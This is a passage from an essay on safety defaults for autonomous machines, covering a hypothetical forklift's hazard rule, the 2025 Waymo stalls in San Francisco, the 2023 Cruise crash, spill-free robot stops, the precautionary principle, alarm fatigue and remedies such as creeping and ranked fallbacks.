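Joint prediction would also let the forklift move, but it relies on the assumption that anyone in the way will step aside, not on evidence that nobody is there. Sam is facing a low shelf with his back to the aisle and hasn't noticed the forklift, so he wouldn't know to step aside.

### Waiting for an answer in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described videos of driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

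The cars already had a rule to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car might also ask a remote worker to confirm that it should go. Waymo had introduced these checks early on, "out of an abundance of caution". Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests in a short time that a backlog built up.

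Waymo (2026) gave California's transport regulator a timeline. Some signals were dark from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to rise far above their usual volume, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended service at about 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of those stops. Not all of the stops were at dark signals, because traffic jams and other drivers also held cars up.

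SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this seems to be the number of stops, not cars. It also says that at least three Waymo cars hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Waymo had told the regulator in January of a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold in at least one case.

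Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That is fair about the staffing, but the cars' design also made their fallback depend on a prompt reply, and the power outage that prompted their questions also slowed the replies. The outage affected mobile phone networks too, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

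Such a system can fail quickly when requests increase. Suppose ten forklifts share one supervisor, who takes two minutes over each request and so can answer 30 an hour. If each forklift asks once per hour of driving, the supervisor can easily keep up. If a fault makes each one ask after every five minutes of driving, 30 answers allow the ten forklifts a combined total of only 150 minutes of driving per hour, so on average seven or eight of them will be standing still. Some may also block each other. Stanford CIS noted that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing them might require releasing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

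Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests. It can also tell its cars that a region has lost power, so that they "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights, as a Waymo manager explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This removes the bottleneck, but it also removes the safeguard of a remote worker's check. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often remote workers had been telling cars not to go, and Waymo did not give that figure in its statement or in its account of the outage to the regulator. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo also declined to disclose how many remote workers it has for each car.

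### When pulling over does the damage

Two years earlier in the same city, a driverless car harmed a pedestrian by pulling over. On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of the driverless car, which belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the driverless car hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over (Cruise, 2024).

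Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from that investigation and a technical report published with it:

1. The car hit the pedestrian at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her with a front wheel, and came to a halt 1.78 seconds after the impact.
2. Its software classified the collision as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after halting, the car set off again to pull over.
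3. It dragged her at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving.
4. Her body made a wheel slip. The software treated the slip as a fault in the car and brought it to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

The car pulled over to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman notes that, despite the name, this only has to be a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the least risky option.

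A version of the hazard default had worked moments earlier, when the software lost track of the pedestrian but detected something in the road ahead and braked in case it was a person. The software did not apply the same default to the space beneath the car afterwards. If the car had needed to clear `person_under(car)` before moving after any collision, it should have stayed where it was, because its laser sensors had a poor view of the area close to its body. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software never identified them.

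Koopman recommends something similar. After a collision, a car should locate every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it, before it moves, and a short wait for remote help is justified even if it holds up traffic. He also suggests that a company might have chosen otherwise because robotaxis stranded in traffic had already drawn intense criticism. Pressure to avoid obstructions like those later seen in the 2025 power cut may have contributed to the 2023 design.

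Simply stopping a machine can hurt someone if it is carrying something. *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots* (Hynninen and Kyrki, 2026) describes an emergency stop designed for a robot arm that holds an open container. In one test, cited by Tsai and colleagues, a stop that ignored the liquid halted the arm in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. A stop that allowed for the liquid took 0.87 seconds, and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees.

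How much tilt is safe depends on the container. In a round cup of radius *R*, liquid whose surface is a height *h* below the rim reaches the edge at an angle β given by

$$\tan\beta = \frac{h}{R}$$

For a cup with a radius of four centimetres, filled to one centimetre below the rim, the limit is 14 degrees. Hynninen and Kyrki's software repeatedly calculates the fastest stop within the limit. It penalises exceeding the limit far more heavily than continued movement, so the robot stops more slowly when that is needed to avoid a spill. The calculation assumes that the liquid is level when the stop begins, so it depends on the robot having moved smoothly until then.

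Tsai and colleagues imagine a household robot that delivers a container on two occasions. The container is empty on the first trip and full on the second, and a person steps into the robot's path each time. The robot's usual stop works with the empty container but throws water from the full one towards the person. A gentler stop would avoid both the collision and the spill, but only if it began earlier. If the robot can't avoid both, Tsai and colleagues would prioritize avoiding the person over limiting the spill, though that order is debatable if the liquid is scalding.

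### When the rule forbids everything

The forklift's plan for waiting has no guard, because engineers assumed that waiting at the mouth of an aisle hurts nobody. The hazard list for waiting is empty for the same reason, so the verified property provides no useful information about that action. Adding hazards to the list can create a contradiction.

Suppose the forklift has stopped across a fire door in aisle 3. Staying is dangerous if somebody needs to get out, and moving is dangerous if somebody is beside the forklift. In the core's terms:

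```
forbidden(Act) :- needs_clear(Act, H), hazard(H).

needs_clear(stay, exit_needed(door3)).
needs_clear(move, person_near(aisle3)).
```

If the smoke detector is offline and the cameras can't see behind the racking, neither hazard has been ruled out, so the rule forbids the forklift from either staying or moving. The forklift will stay because it doesn't move without a command, even though nobody has judged staying to be safer.

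The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the same objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which call for regulation whenever an activity might cause serious harm, even without proof. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that such a principle forbids every course, including doing nothing, because every course carries risks. Banning nuclear power, for example, might lead a country to burn more coal. He thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook others. An engineer who lists three hazards for entering an aisle and none for waiting outside it makes the same mistake.

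Defenders of precaution have answered by narrowing the principle. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limited it to cases where nobody has reliable probabilities, the unacceptable outcomes are realistic, and people have little to gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees. In those cases, one should choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The forklift at the mouth of the aisle comes close to meeting these conditions, and the worst outcome is usually a late pallet if it waits and a death if it enters. At the fire door, the worst outcome of either choice is death, so Gardiner's version doesn't determine which to choose.

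Daniel Steel proposed a consistency test in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), under which a version of the principle must not forbid the precaution it recommends. A version can pass by requiring some evidence of a danger before anyone acts on it. The hazard default requires none, so it is the kind of rule to which Sunstein's objection applies. Engineers could presume a person in the forklift's path without evidence but require a sign of fire, such as a sounding alarm, before `exit_needed(door3)` counts against staying. The forklift would then have a permitted action, but it would sometimes block a door that somebody needs.

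Sunstein accepted a narrower principle for catastrophic risks. His objection defeats a default that applies equally to every action, but not one that applies only to leaving a place where waiting is known to be harmless.

Engineers can also design a system so that the conflict rarely arises, which regulators often can't do. Careful drivers don't enter a level crossing until there is room to leave it on the far side. The forklift could follow the same rule at fire doors, entering only when its clearances will last until it reaches a safe place to wait. The core would have to check further ahead, so the forklift would need more clearances and wait more often, but it would wait in a safer place.

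### Ignored alarms and disabled safeguards

If a listed hazard is present on 1% of occasions, and the forklift also stops on 33% of the others, only about 3% of its stops involve a real hazard. A supervisor who checks the aisle after every stop will find nothing about 97 times in 100.

In a 2014 study, Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days from the monitors of 461 intensive-care patients. They checked 12,671 of the alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false. A year later, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues reported from video recordings in a children's hospital that nurses responded more slowly to an alarm the more alarms needing no action they had been exposed to in the previous two hours. Busy shifts could explain part of the delay, but the pattern is consistent with people learning from experience that alarms seldom matter.

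People also bypass safeguards, and a guard that gets in the way of the job gives them a reason to do so every day. A 2006 study for Germany's industrial accident insurers estimated that workers bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines at least some of the time. The estimate is rough because it came from a survey rather than inspections.

In the warehouse, the easiest way to defeat the default is to enter a clearance without looking. If a tired supervisor does that for one request in ten, a person in the aisle has up to a 10% chance of a false clear, twice the miss rate of the camera in the earlier examples. Managers can check for this by comparing how long each clearance took with how long it takes to walk the aisle. If many clearances took two seconds, they should suspect a fault in the hazard list or the detectors before they blame the supervisor.

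### What each remedy does to the guarantee

Slowing down keeps the most of the original guarantee. A machine moving at speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and braking deceleration *a*, needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. With half a second to react and braking at 2 metres per second squared, a forklift needs 3.75 metres from a speed of 3 metres per second, but only 0.75 metres from a speed of 1. If its scanner reliably detects people within one metre, it can creep forward by clearing one metre at a time instead of the whole aisle. The property to verify becomes that it never goes faster than it can stop within the area it has cleared.

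Creeping works only if other hazards have been ruled out, though. Oil that cut the braking to 0.5 metres per second squared would double the stopping distance to 1.5 metres, and creeping does not protect against a stack that is about to fall. The vehicle also has to slow down early. The Cruise car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. Koopman observes that Californian law requires drivers to slow down in that situation.

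Looking again clears many chance failures, but it also gives a detector more chances to miss somebody. Suppose that, when Sam is in the aisle, each look gives "present" half the time, "unknown" 45% of the time and "absent" 5% of the time. If the forklift keeps looking until it gets an answer other than "unknown", the chance of a false clear is

$$\frac{0.05}{1 - 0.45} \approx 9\%$$

which is nearly double the chance from one look. It would be far worse if the core also discarded answers of "present" and tried again. With independent looks, ten attempts would then give a false clear 40% of the time. The core avoids this because reports don't expire. Engineers should also limit the number of attempts and move the camera between them, since a second look from the same place has the same blind corner.

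If the machine asks a person to confirm that a hazard is absent, the limit on false clears has to account for that person's mistakes and for the temptation to approve without checking. The system also needs a rule for what the machine does when nobody replies. A forklift could back out to a marked bay after five minutes, provided it has clearances for the route, and the core could stop sending forklifts into aisles when the queue of requests grows too long. Neither step weakens the guarantee, because the system still doesn't grant a clearance without a reply.

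Ranking fallbacks by harm is the only one of these remedies that deals with the fire door. Dennis and colleagues' aircraft agent already chose the least unethical plan when it had no ethical one, and Tsai and colleagues similarly call for explicit priorities between safeguards that conflict. The guarantee becomes weaker but remains provable. For every available action *b*,

$$\Box\,\bigl(A\,a \wedge \neg B\,\mathit{clear}(a) \;\rightarrow\; \neg B\,\mathit{clear}(b) \wedge \mathit{rank}(a) \le \mathit{rank}(b)\bigr)$$

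where *clear* means that every hazard listed for the action has been ruled out, and a lower rank means less harm. In words, the core takes an uncleared action only when it has no cleared one, and then takes the least harmful. The proof doesn't show that the ranking is right, and one fixed order won't suit every situation. Staying put should rank above pulling over when somebody may be under the car, but not when the car is standing on a railway line and the road around it is plainly empty.

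Finally, engineers can reserve the default for severe hazards. Cutting the list from 20 hazards to 5 reduces needless stops from 33% of cycles to about 10%, if the failure rate for each hazard stays at 2%. The proof then covers only those five, and the core can handle the others with ordinary guards or a cost threshold. But severity depends on what the machine is doing. A puddle that only dirties a forklift's tyres at walking pace could keep it from braking in time at full speed, so engineers have to rate each hazard separately for each action.
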